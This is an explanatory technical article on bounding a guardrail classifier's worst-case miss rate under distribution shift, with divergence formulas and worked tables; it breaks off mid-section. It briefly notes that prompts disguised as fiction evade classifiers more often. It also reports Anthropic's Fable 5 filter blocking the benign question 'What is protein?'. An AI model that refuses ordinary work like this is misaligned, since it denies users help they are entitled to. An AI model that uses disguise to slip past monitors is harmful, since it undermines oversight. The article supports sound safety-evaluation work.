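# Worst-case estimates of a safety classifier's failure rate under distribution shift

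## What is being estimated, and why is a held-out test not enough?

A safety classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or acceptable. Most of the classifiers discussed here are guardrail models, which screen users' messages to a language model and its replies. Developers measure a classifier's failure rate on a test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. In use, the classifier receives other inputs and may fail on them more often. Distributionally robust risk estimation gives an upper bound on that failure rate. An evaluator states how far the real inputs could differ from the test inputs, then computes the highest failure rate that any inputs within those limits could produce. For several ways of stating the limits, a short formula gives the bound.

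### Scores, thresholds and misses

OpenAI runs a free moderation model that developers can call on any text or image. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, such as harassment, self-harm and advice on crimes, plus a single true-or-false flag. Developers can act on the flag or set their own rule using the scores.

Most guardrails have the structure described in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026). A language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, a final layer takes a weighted sum of them, and a sigmoid function converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the input if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, gets its score by comparing how likely it is to output "safe" or "unsafe" as its next word, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses it with a threshold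 of 0.5.

A classifier can miss a harmful input, which scores below the threshold and passes, or raise a false alarm on an acceptable input that scores above it. An example of a false alarm is the question "What is protein?", which set off the filter on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anthropic says it tuned the Fable 5 checks to put robustness first, even though they sometimes block benign technical work.

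Developers often set the threshold by the false-alarm rate, because ordinary traffic is plentiful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. A later version of their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Neither number measures the miss rate, because that requires inputs already known to be harmful.

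Write *f*(*X*) for the score of an input *X* and τ for the threshold. The miss rate is

$$p = \Pr\big(f(X) \le \tau \mid X \text{ is harmful}\big).$$

The condition after the bar matters a good deal. Take a classifier with a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If one input in a thousand is harmful, it misclassifies about 0.10% of all traffic. If one in ten is harmful, the figure is 0.19%. The overall error rate has nearly doubled although the classifier treats every kind of input exactly as before. The miss rate stays at 1% in both cases, because the calculation leaves the acceptable inputs out. (The *number* of misses does change: out of a million inputs, 10 harmful ones get through in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Anyone who wants expected harm has to multiply the miss rate by the volume of harmful traffic.)

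Published figures that look similar can have different denominators. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations and missed 5.2%, with no false alarms. The 5.2% is a miss rate in the sense used here, measured on synthetic prompts. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that a monitor finds 78% of the conversations flagged by a heavier classifier. That denominator excludes harmful conversations the heavier classifier missed, so the monitor's true miss rate could be well above 22%.

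### What a 1% miss rate assumes

The running example is a classifier that misses 1% of harmful test prompts, so *p* = 0.01. For now, we treat the 1% as exact, as if the test set were enormous.

Holding the test set out of training removes one source of error in the estimated failure rate, the bias from testing a classifier on the data used to choose it. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) show in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if a candidate is fixed in advance, its average loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its true average loss. If the same sample is used to pick the best of many candidates, the winner's estimated loss is too low on average. A developer who tries twenty thresholds on the test set and reports the lowest miss rate will therefore tend to understate the true rate, even without distribution shift. Measuring the chosen threshold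 on fresh test data removes this bias.

Fresh test data from the same source cannot check the other assumption, that future harmful prompts will also come from that source. The 1% miss rate was measured on a particular mixture of prompts. Suppose the test set held 10,000 harmful prompts, of which 9,000 were blunt requests and 1,000 were disguised as fiction. The classifier missed 45 of the blunt requests (0.5%) and 55 of the disguised ones (5.5%), for a total of 100 misses, or 1%. If disguised requests grow to half of the harmful traffic, the overall miss rate rises to 3%, even though no individual prompt has become harder to catch.

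Test results also go out of date. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) was published in June 2026, but its evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024 and, it states, do not cover more recent datasets. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, such as 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure summarises performance over all thresholds, so a reader cannot calculate a miss rate from it. It also depends on how much of the test set was harmful, because precision does.

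Small discrepancies can also matter for false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter whose developers set it for a 1% false-alarm rate, which sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750. The paper's remedy is conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds that comes with a proven limit on the false-alarm rate. But the proof requires an assumption close to the one in doubt, which is that the calibration examples and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave their joint probabilities unchanged.

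### The worst case over a set of distributions

A distribution assigns probabilities to possible inputs. The test inputs came from the nominal distribution *P*, and the inputs the classifier receives in use come from the deployment distribution *Q*. When the failure of interest is a miss, both distributions cover only harmful inputs.

Nobody knows *Q*. The evaluator therefore commits to a set of candidates around *P*, the ambiguity set, and assumes that *Q* is one of them. A number called the radius, ρ, usually fixes how far the set extends. Writing 𝒰 for the ambiguity set, the worst-case risk is

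$$R = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_\rho(P)} Q(\text{failure}),$$

where "sup" (supremum) can be read as "the highest value of". Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, define the same quantity for a general loss. Here the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is simply the failure rate.

The blunt-and-disguised example gives a miniature version. Let the miss rates within the two groups stay at 0.5% and 5.5%, and let the ambiguity set contain every mixture in which the disguised share exceeds its tested value of 10% by at most ρ. The worst mixture is the one with the most disguised prompts, and

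$$R = 0.01 + 0.05\,\rho \qquad (0 \le \rho \le 0.9).$$

At ρ = 0, the set contains only *P*, and *R* is the tested 1%. At ρ = 0.4, the disguised share can reach half, and *R* is 3%. At ρ = 0.9, all harmful prompts may be disguised, and *R* reaches its maximum of 5.5%. This set is too simple for real use because it assumes that there are two groups and that nothing changes within them. The sets in the literature drop that assumption, which results in higher upper bounds on the failure rate.

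The upper bound *R* holds only if *Q* is in the ambiguity set. Enlarging the set makes this more plausible, but it can also raise *R* and never lowers it. If the set contains every possible distribution, *R* is 100% whenever even one harmful prompt gets past the classifier, because one distribution in the set consists only of that prompt. So a worst-case figure means very little unless it is reported with its ambiguity set.

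### Kinds of shift

Statisticians sort the differences between *P* and *Q* by what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. For example, a safety classifier might receive more requests disguised as fiction, but a disguised request for a weapon recipe is still harmful. Weber and colleagues give the example of automated driving moving from day to night. They also test a deliberately extreme shift, in which they coloured images of the digits 0 to 4 green and those of 5 to 9 red, trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then swapped the colours. The classifier separated the groups perfectly in training but failed after the swap because it relied mostly on colour rather than shape. It would presumably have performed very well on a held-out sample with the original colours.

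Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs within each label keep their distribution. A chat service that drops its login requirement might see harmful requests go from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, with the same mix of requests among the harmful ones. This doesn't change the miss rate, for the reason given above, but a change in the mix of *harm categories* can. If "harassment" and "weapons" are separate labels, such a change counts as label shift. If both fall under the single label "harmful", it is a shift within the harmful class that changes *p*, and the worst-case calculation has to allow for it.

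The third possibility is a change in what counts as harmful. Suppose a forum used to permit questions such as "how to shoplift", which OpenAI classes as illicit advice, and now forbids them. The same prompts arrive and receive the same scores, but the shoplifting questions that pass are now misses instead of correct decisions. If the old test set contained no shoplifting questions labelled harmful, reweighting its harmful prompts cannot reproduce the new situation, so the evaluator has to relabel the prompts and test again.

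The worst-case formulas assume a fixed classifier and threshold, so they don't account for changes to the classifier itself. A miss rate measured before an update applies only to the old system. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announces an update that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. OpenAI warns that rules built on its moderation scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

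### Estimating, training and certifying

The words "robust" and "worst-case" attach to at least three different tasks, and results from one often get quoted in support of another.

This section is about estimation, which means computing *R* for a given classifier. Training searches many possible classifiers for the one with the lowest *R*. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues treat these as separate problems, with estimation as a maximisation over distributions nested inside a minimisation over decisions. Much of the literature studies both together, under the name distributionally robust optimization. An evaluator needs only the inner maximisation. Evidence that robust training improves classifiers has no direct bearing on how high an existing classifier's failure rate could get.

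Certification checks whether a classifier's verdict on a single input, or a region of inputs, stays the same under every small perturbation. In image recognition, this usually means checking whether changing each pixel by at most ε can flip the label. Kezins and colleagues point out that text has no obvious counterpart, because a small step between tokens has no fixed meaning. They instead draw a box around the classifier's internal representations of known harmful prompts and compute the lowest score anywhere in the box, which takes a single evaluation at its worst point. For all three classifiers they trained, every box contained points below the threshold.

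That is a real finding about the boxes, and it does not translate into a miss rate. A box can contain points that no actual prompt produces, and the method cannot turn a failing point back into text. Nor does it attach probabilities to the points. A classifier could fail such a check and still have a low worst-case risk, if the failing points are rare under every distribution in the ambiguity set. (The same paper also computes a probability of correct classification under a fitted mixture of bell curves. That comes closer to a failure rate, but for one distribution and not for the worst of a set.)

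### Where the method comes from, and what a closed form buys

The idea is older than machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed dropping probabilities altogether and planning for the worst value in a set. This approach was neglected for two decades before it became robust optimisation. Because planning for the worst single value can be far too cautious, researchers returned to sets of distributions. The early sets followed Scarf in fixing moments such as the mean and variance, but very different distributions can share the same moments. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues were among those who instead used neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, with a radius that shrinks as data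 accumulate. Machine-learning researchers adopted both kinds of set, mostly for training. Weber and colleagues (2022) address a problem closer to the one here, bounding the error of already trained neural networks, including large image classifiers, without using their internals.

Computing *R* is hard in general because the unknown is a whole distribution. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues describes the task as an optimisation over infinitely many variables. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) gives an algorithm that improves its answer step by step, and at every step returns an interval containing the worst-case risk over the structured set it considers. Other methods need a smooth loss, which a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't provide because it jumps from 0 to 1.

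A closed form gives *R* without a search over distributions. For ambiguity sets that only reweight the tested inputs, the formula needs only *p* and ρ, so an outside auditor can use it with a table of verdicts and no access to the model, and anyone can check the result with a calculator. The formula can also be solved for the ρ that corresponds to a given miss rate. In the miniature example, an evaluator who can tolerate a miss rate of 2% solves 0.01 + 0.05ρ = 0.02 and gets ρ = 0.2, which means the miss rate stays within tolerance until disguised prompts exceed 30% of harmful traffic. People who know the traffic can debate whether that is likely to happen without knowing the mathematics.

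## How far can the failure rate rise if known cases change in frequency?

If the prompts that a classifier misses become more common, its miss rate rises. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the search over distributions reduces to a problem about two numbers, the tested miss rate *p* and the deployment miss rate *q*, so the formulas for how far the miss rate can rise need only *p* and ρ.

### Reducing a distribution to two numbers

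Write *L*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) for the weight of a prompt *x*. A weight of 3 means that the prompt is three times as common in deployment as in testing. The weights average to 1 under *P*, because the probabilities in *Q* have to add up to 1. To measure how far they stray from 1, choose a convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0 and average it:

$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(L(X))\big].$$

Each *f*-divergence is defined by a function *f*: (*t* − 1)² for chi-square, |*t* − 1|/2 for total variation, and *t* ln *t* for Kullback-Leibler. A divergence ball contains every *Q* whose divergence from *P* is at most ρ. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, write the worst-case risk as the highest average of *L* times the loss, over all non-negative weights *L* with average 1 and average *f*(*L*) at most ρ. In this form, the problem has one unknown for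 every possible prompt.

The worst case can be found using only two weights, one shared by all the missed prompts and one shared by all the caught prompts. Take a test set of 10,000 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 100. Suppose that in deployment 50 of the missed prompts become nine times as common and the other 50 keep their old frequency. The missed prompts then have an average weight of 5, and the new miss rate *q* is 5%. Giving all 100 missed prompts a weight of 5 instead keeps the miss rate at 5% but lowers the divergence. Under chi-square, the missed prompts contribute an average of (64 + 0)/2 = 32 each with the uneven weights and 16 each with the even ones. Every *f* the evaluator could choose is convex, so replacing the weights within either group with their average never increases the divergence.

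So a search for the worst *Q* can ignore every uneven candidate. The remaining ones multiply all failures by *q*/*p* and all successes by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), and the only unknown left is *q*:

$$R = \max\Big\{q \le 1 : \; p\,f\!\left(\tfrac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\tfrac{1-q}{1-p}\right) \le \rho \Big\}.$$

Other authors reach the same result by different methods. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) start from the data-processing inequality, which implies that a coarser description of the data (here, only "missed" or "caught" for each prompt) cannot increase a divergence. They want prediction sets that still contain the right answer often enough after a shift, so their function tracks how far a success rate can fall, and they compute it by binary search. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses that function to bound the probability of any event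 under the shifted distribution. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) solves for the worst distribution directly and finds that the weight of each case depends only on its loss, so a pass-or-fail loss, which takes two values, gives two weights.

The worst distribution is rather artificial. It makes every missed prompt more common by the same factor, whether the prompt concerns fraud or explosives, and real traffic would hardly change like that. The bound is still valid for realistic shifts inside the ball, but it may be well above the failure rate they produce. (Whether a number computed from *p* and ρ alone tells anyone more than *p* does is a fair objection, and a separate one.)

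### The formulas

Chi-square takes two lines of algebra. Putting (*t* − 1)² into the two-number problem gives

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{p} + \frac{(q-p)^2}{1-p} = \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le \rho, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = p + \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

For total variation, both terms equal |*q* − *p*|/2, so *R* = *p* + ρ. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the corresponding lower bound for a success rate β, which can fall as far as β − ρ but not below zero.

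Under a density-ratio limit, no prompt can become more than *k* times as common, so failures as a group cannot either, and *R* = *kp*. In Zhou and Liu's equivalent description, *Q* is allowed exactly when it describes a subpopulation that makes up at least 1/*k* of *P*. With *k* = 5, the bound therefore covers the miss rate in every group containing at least a fifth of the harmful prompts, including groups that nobody has labeled.

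Contamination replaces a share ε of the tested traffic with traffic from an arbitrary distribution *G*, so *Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*G*. In the worst case, *G* consists entirely of failures and *R* = (1 − ε)*p* + ε. Contamination keeps the weights at or above 1 − ε, whereas the density-ratio limit keeps them at or below *k*.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, use contamination to explain what a total variation ball permits, which is for a hypothetical adversary to add a share ε of failures and also delete a share ε of successes. If *p* = 1% and ε = 5%, adding failures alone raises the rate to 5.95%, while deleting successes alone raises it to only 0.01/0.95, or 1.05%. Doing both gives 6%, which matches the total variation formula, so nearly all of the increase comes from the added failures.

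Kullback-Leibler has no algebraic solution. *R* is the value of *q* above *p* at which

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \rho.$$

The left side increases with *q*, so an evaluator can find the root by repeatedly halving an interval. For *p* = 1% and ρ = 0.1 nats (units of the natural logarithm), *q* = 5% gives 0.041, which is too low, and *q* = 10% gives 0.144, which is too high. The root is 8.1%. Finding the radius for a given miss rate needs no search. If the evaluator can tolerate a 5% miss rate, substituting *q* = 0.05 into the left side shows that the miss rate stays within that limit up to a radius of 0.041 nats.

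The Hellinger distance *H* compares the square roots of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same input, and for two outcomes the ball *H* ≤ ρ becomes

$$\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} \ge 1-\rho^2.$$

Writing *p* = sin²*a* and *q* = sin²*b* turns the left side into cos(*b* − *a*). The angle *b* can thus exceed *a* by at most arccos(1 − ρ²), which gives

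$$R = \sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \arccos(1-\rho^2)\big)$$

until the two angles add up to 90 degrees, at which point *R* is 1.

The last column in the following table repeats the calculation for a classifier that is ten times better.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case risk *R*, capped at 1 | Radius | *R* if *p* = 1% | *R* if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | *p* + ρ | 0.05 | 6.0% | 5.1% |
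| Contamination | (1 − ε)*p* + ε | ε = 0.05 | 5.95% | 5.1% |
| Density ratio | *kp* | *k* = 5 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Chi-square | *p* + √(ρ*p*(1 − *p*)) | 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Kullback-Leibler | root of the equation above | 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Hellinger | sin²(arcsin√*p* + arccos(1 − ρ²)) | 0.1 | 5.7% | 3.0% |

A tenfold improvement in the classifier cuts the density-ratio bound tenfold but barely changes the total variation bound. Even with a perfect test result, *p* = 0, the total variation and contamination bounds would be 5% and the Hellinger bound 2%, because those three sets can include inputs that *P* never produces, and the worst case assumes that the classifier fails on them. The density-ratio, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets exclude such inputs. If a new way of disguising requests had no chance of appearing in the test, any *Q* that contains it would be infinitely far from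 *P* in chi-square and Kullback-Leibler, and no finite *k* would cover it. The formulas for these three sets therefore cover only changes in the frequency of known cases, and they all give *R* = 0 when *p* = 0.

### Why equal radii are not comparable

A radius of 0.1 describes a different amount of change in each distance, so the table doesn't show that Kullback-Leibler is the most pessimistic choice or chi-square the most optimistic. Total variation and Hellinger cannot exceed 1, Kullback-Leibler and chi-square have no upper limit, and density ratios start at 1.

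The same divergence can be defined with different constants or units, which changes the bound. Cauchois and colleagues and Zhou and Liu define the chi-square divergence with a factor of ½ in front, so their radius of 0.1 is 0.2 in the convention used here, which raises the bound for *p* = 1% from 4.1% to 5.4%. Cauchois and colleagues print the function without the ½ next to a closed form that assumes it, so anyone copying the closed form should check the factor. Similarly, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.1 bits is only 0.069 nats, which lowers the bound from 8.1% to 6.6%.

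Kuhn and colleagues show that the leading term in an expansion of the worst case is the same for all smooth divergences after rescaling, so very small radii can be converted from one divergence to another. For example, when *p* = 1%, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.001 gives a bound of 1.48%, and a chi-square radius of 0.002 gives 1.44%. The conversion is poor at the larger radii where an evaluator of rare failures would want to use it. At a hundred times the radii above, the bounds are 8.1% and 5.4%.

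A better comparison takes one actual shift and measures it in every distance. Take the earlier example in which disguised prompts grew from 10% to half of the harmful traffic and the miss rate rose from 1% to 3%. An evaluator who knew the size of this shift exactly, but not which prompts had become more common, would get these bounds:

| Ambiguity set | Smallest radius that covers the shift | *R* at that radius |
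|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 5 | 5.0% |
| Chi-square | 1.78 | 14.3% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.51 nats | 22.5% |
| Hellinger | 0.32 | 28.6% |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 41.0% |
| Contamination | 0.44 | 45.0% |

All six bounds are correct, but they differ by a factor of nine. Total variation measures how much of the traffic has changed, here 40%, and in the worst case all of that 40% moves to prompts that the classifier misses. Under the density-ratio limit, no prompt has become more than five times as common, and that alone keeps the misses below 5%.

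Total variation can instead give the lower bound. If a rare type of prompt grows from 0.1% to 2% of harmful traffic, the density ratio is 20 and its bound is 20%, while total variation is 0.019 and its bound is 2.9%. An evaluator willing to assume limits on several distances at once can use the lowest of the resulting bounds, because every bound holds for a *Q* that meets all the limits.

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, ran a larger comparison. They work in control engineering, where a chance constraint requires the probability of some violation to stay below a limit. For divergence balls, an engineer can enforce the limit over the whole ball by enforcing a stricter limit under the nominal distribution, a substitution that *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) also describes. It amounts to solving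 the formulas above for *p*. Heinlein and colleagues took 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2, and found for each distance the centre and the smallest radius that covered all of them. They then calculated how low the nominal violation rate had to be to keep the worst case at 1%:

| Distance | Radius needed | Highest nominal rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
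| Density ratio | 2.05 | 0.49% |
| Chi-square | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.19 | 0% (as reported) |
| Hellinger | 0.23 | 0% |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0% |

The zeros for Hellinger and total variation follow from the floor described above. With a total variation radius of 0.24, the worst case is at least 24% however good the system is, so no test result could certify a limit of 1%. In this example, the density ratio allowed a higher nominal rate than any other distance for every limit below 40%.

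Heinlein and colleagues could choose the nominal distribution, and they picked a different one for each distance. For the density ratio, they needed one with a standard deviation of 2.03, larger than that of any of the 25 distributions, because otherwise the ratio would have grown without limit in the tails. Someone evaluating a safety classifier on an existing test set cannot choose the nominal distribution. If unusual prompts are much rarer in the test set than in deployment, *k* has to be very large, and the advantage at low failure rates disappears.

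### A bound from the mean and variance

The two-number argument relies on the loss being 0 or 1. Weber and colleagues prove a bound for Hellinger balls that works for any loss with a known maximum *M* and requires only the loss's mean and variance under *P*. They adapt a technique that quantum chemists use to bound the expected value of a measurement.

The derivation represents each distribution by the square root of its density, which behaves like a vector of length 1 because its square integrates to 1. The inner product of the vectors for *P* and *Q* is 1 − *H*², so closer distributions have a smaller angle between their vectors. Multiplying the vector for *P* by *M* − ℓ, the amount by which the loss ℓ falls short of its maximum, produces a third vector. The inner products among the three vectors form a 3 × 3 table called a Gram matrix, whose determinant is never negative.

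The mean, the variance and the Hellinger distance fix every entry of the table except the inner product between the vector for *Q* and the third vector. The determinant is a quadratic function of that entry, so requiring it to be non-negative confines the entry to the interval between two roots. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then converts the lower root into a minimum for the average of *M* − ℓ under *Q*, which is the same as a maximum for the average loss. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is

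$$R \le \mu + 2C\sigma + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M-\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\right], \qquad C = (1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}.$$

For a pass-or-fail loss, *M* = 1, μ = *p* and σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), and the bracket simplifies to 1 − 2*p*. Expanding the sine in the exact Hellinger formula gives the same terms, so for failure rates the bound equals the exact worst case. For *p* = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the three terms are 1.00%, 2.78% and 1.95%, which add up to the 5.7% in the table. The bound applies as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √*p*. For *p* = 1%, this allows radii up to about 0.95, where the bound reaches 100%.

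The bound also applies to the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example at least as high as a random negative one. If the positive and negative distributions each shift by a Hellinger distance of up to ρ, the distribution of pairs shifts by up to √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)), which is 0.14 for ρ = 0.1. A guardrail with an AUC of 0.99 misranks 1% of pairs of one harmful and one acceptable example. After such a shift, it could misrank 8.7% of them, which would lower its AUC to 0.913.

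### Tests on image and text classifiers

Weber and colleagues computed their bounds for four standard datasets: ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 categories; CIFAR-10, with small images in ten; Yelp reviews; and SNLI, with sentence pairs for testing language understanding. The classifiers were large neural networks, including EfficientNet-B7 for ImageNet and BERT for Yelp. All of the bounds allowed for sampling error and held with 99% confidence. They describe the ImageNet result as the first guarantee of its kind at that scale to be non-vacuous, meaning that the bound on the error is below its trivial maximum. This is a computational achievement, because earlier methods could not handle such networks, but being non-vacuous is a weak standard for an evaluator. At *p* = 1%, the population formula gives a non-vacuous bound for every radius below 0.95.

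The paper compares the bounds with measured errors under 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, made by thinning out some classes, removing others and adding unseen ones. The bounds held, and the measured errors were clearly below them. One reason for the gap is that random mixes are unlikely to hit the worst case. Another is that a Hellinger ball includes every kind of shift of a given size, while this experiment changed only the class mix. An evaluator who is confident that only the mix will change can get a tighter estimate by measuring the failure rate in each class and finding the worst mix, as in the blunt-and-disguised example.

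The bounds were much tighter on Colored MNIST, the green and red digits from the earlier example of covariate shift. The shifted data blended the original images with colour-swapped ones, keeping a share γ of the originals. The two kinds of image never coincide, so the Hellinger distance between the originals and the blend is √(1 − √γ). The classifier made no errors on the original images, and putting *p* = 0 and this distance into the exact formula gives *R* = 1 − γ, the share of swapped images. If the classifier gets all of the swapped images wrong, its real error is also 1 − γ, and the bound is exact. The bound fits closely here because the shift was built to consist of new failures, as the worst case assumes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how close the bound would be for a gradual change in ordinary traffic.

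The comparison with Wasserstein certificates used an even more artificial setting. These certificates limit how far inputs move rather than how much their frequencies change, and the two earlier methods chosen for comparison also need smooth models and losses. The experiment therefore used two bell-shaped clouds of points in a plane, a small network, and a smooth loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, instead of the 0–1 loss. Shifting every point by the same vector δ puts the shifted data at a Wasserstein distance of ‖δ‖ and a Hellinger distance of √(1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/8)) from the original, so both kinds of certificate can be applied to the same shift.

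One of the Wasserstein certificates quickly became useless as δ grew, and both became looser as the network got wider or deeper. The Hellinger bound hardly changed with network size, because it uses only the mean and variance of the loss. It would still have been loose for a rare failure. Moving the points by one standard deviation gives a Hellinger distance of 0.34, and at that radius a 1% failure rate has a worst case of 31%. The experiment supports using the Hellinger bound when the alternative is a certificate that relies on the smoothness of a large network, but it doesn't establish that divergence balls describe moving inputs well.

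### When some failures are worse than others

A miss rate counts a missed insult and a missed request for nerve-agent instructions equally. Replacing the 0–1 loss with a severity score weights each miss by its harm, with caught prompts scoring 0. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful prompts, and nine-tenths of the misses have severity 0.2 while the rest have severity 1, the average severity per harmful prompt is 0.0028, with a standard deviation of 0.037.

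Zhou and Liu prove that over a chi-square ball the average loss is at most the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is μ + √ρ σ in the convention used here. The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality once. The increase in average loss equals the covariance between weights and losses, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. At ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.014, five times the tested average. The Hellinger bound at 0.1 is 0.033, and 5% contamination gives 0.053. Almost all of the contamination figure comes from the added 5%, which is all at the maximum severity of 1.

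That maximum comes from the severity scale. If severity is measured in money lost or people hurt, it may have no natural upper limit, and then the contamination formula gives no finite bound. For any ε above zero, *G* can consist of increasingly severe failures, which raise the average loss without limit. Total variation and Hellinger balls have the same problem, because each contains some contaminated distributions. The chi-square bound stays finite whenever the loss has finite variance under *P*, because reweighting cannot introduce a failure worse than those *P* already produces.

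An evaluator could just declare a maximum, but the answer would then depend heavily on a number with no evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues derive a limit from the data instead. They find a region, the bulk set, that contains most of the nominal distribution, and allow contamination only inside it. The worst case over the region has a closed form:

$$R_{\text{bulk}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bulk}}[\ell] + \varepsilon \sup_{\text{bulk}} \ell.$$

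The first part is the ordinary average loss inside the region, and the second is the highest loss there. If the loss is pass-or-fail and the region includes both passes and failures, this is the contamination formula again, with *p* measured inside the region.

To choose the region, they split the data in two. They use one half to determine the region's shape, usually an ellipsoid around the mean that follows the correlations in the data. They then use the other half to enlarge the shape until it provably holds at least 1 − γ of the nominal distribution. Certifying 95% of the distribution with 95% confidence takes about 740 examples in the second half, and they acknowledge that samples of roughly this size may be too large for some applications.

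The shape determines which cases count as possible. A box lets every feature take an extreme value independently of the others, so it can include combinations that would never occur and make the highest loss unnecessarily large. Chen and colleagues recommend using the ellipsoid by default and a box only when the threat is independent extremes.

Inputs outside the region still occur, and their theorem adds a separate term for them:

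$$M_r\,\big((1-\varepsilon)\gamma + \varepsilon\,G(\text{outside})\big)^{1-1/r}.$$

*M*ᵣ measures the typical size of losses in deployment, which for *r* = 2 is the root mean square. The tail part, which contains *M*ᵣ, can easily be larger than the bulk part. For example, suppose γ = 0.05 and there is 5% contamination, all of it inside the region. If losses inside the region average 1 and reach at most 20, and the root mean square loss in deployment is 10, the bulk part is about 2.0 (after a small correction for inputs that fall outside the region) and the tail part adds 2.2.

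The value of 10 is hard to justify because it describes losses under the deployment distribution, which the evaluator hasn't seen. According to the paper, neither this quantity nor the contamination share can generally be observed from the original data. The theorem gives a finite bound if the evaluator makes an assumption about the average size of extreme losses. That assumption is weaker than assuming a hard maximum, but it still has to be defended.

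### Contamination and groups in toxic-comment data

Chen and colleagues also tested their approach on a task close to content moderation, using CivilComments, a public dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. They divided the test comments into 16 overlapping slices by label and by the identity group mentioned. Each slice has only one label, so its error rate is either a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

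The experiment concerns training. A method called GroupDRO trains a classifier to do as well as possible on the worst mixture of groups, and the authors added a contamination term to protect against changes that the grouping does not capture. Over 20 runs, they obtained the following accuracies:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 2.2% |
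| Chi-square robust training | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Training on the worst share of cases | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| GroupDRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| GroupDRO with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Filtering the training data to the bulk set without the contamination term gave 45.3% accuracy on the worst slice, about the same as plain GroupDRO, so the gain came from the term. All of the classifiers were simple, with fixed word-fragment features and a single trained layer, to keep the comparison between training methods clean, so their accuracies are not a guide to modern guardrails. The experiment also did not test the formula as a bound, because training used a smooth approximation of the highest loss.

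The row for ordinary training is relevant to estimation, though. That classifier has an error rate of 10.9% overall and 97.8% on its worst slice. The contamination formula with ε = 0.05 gives a worst case of 15.4%, far below the 97.8% that would result if all traffic came from that slice. The slice can make up at most about 11% of the test comments, because otherwise its errors alone would exceed the total. A bound that covers a shift to that slice must therefore allow a density ratio of at least about 9, and at *k* = 9 the bound is 98%.

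## What if the test sample is small or contains no failures?

The worst-case formulas treat *p*, the classifier's failure rate on inputs like the tested ones, as known, but a test only gives an estimate of it. A classifier that misses 100 of 10,000 harmful prompts and one that misses 1 of 100 both have an observed miss rate of 1%, yet the smaller test is compatible with a true rate above 4%. Testing more prompts from the same source reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't show how far the inputs will shift, so the evaluator still has to assume a radius.

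### An upper limit for the miss rate

The usual tool for the sampling error is the Clopper-Pearson limit, from 1934. Suppose the classifier misses *k* of *n* independently drawn harmful prompts. The limit *U* is the highest miss rate at which a count of *k* or fewer would still have probability at least δ:

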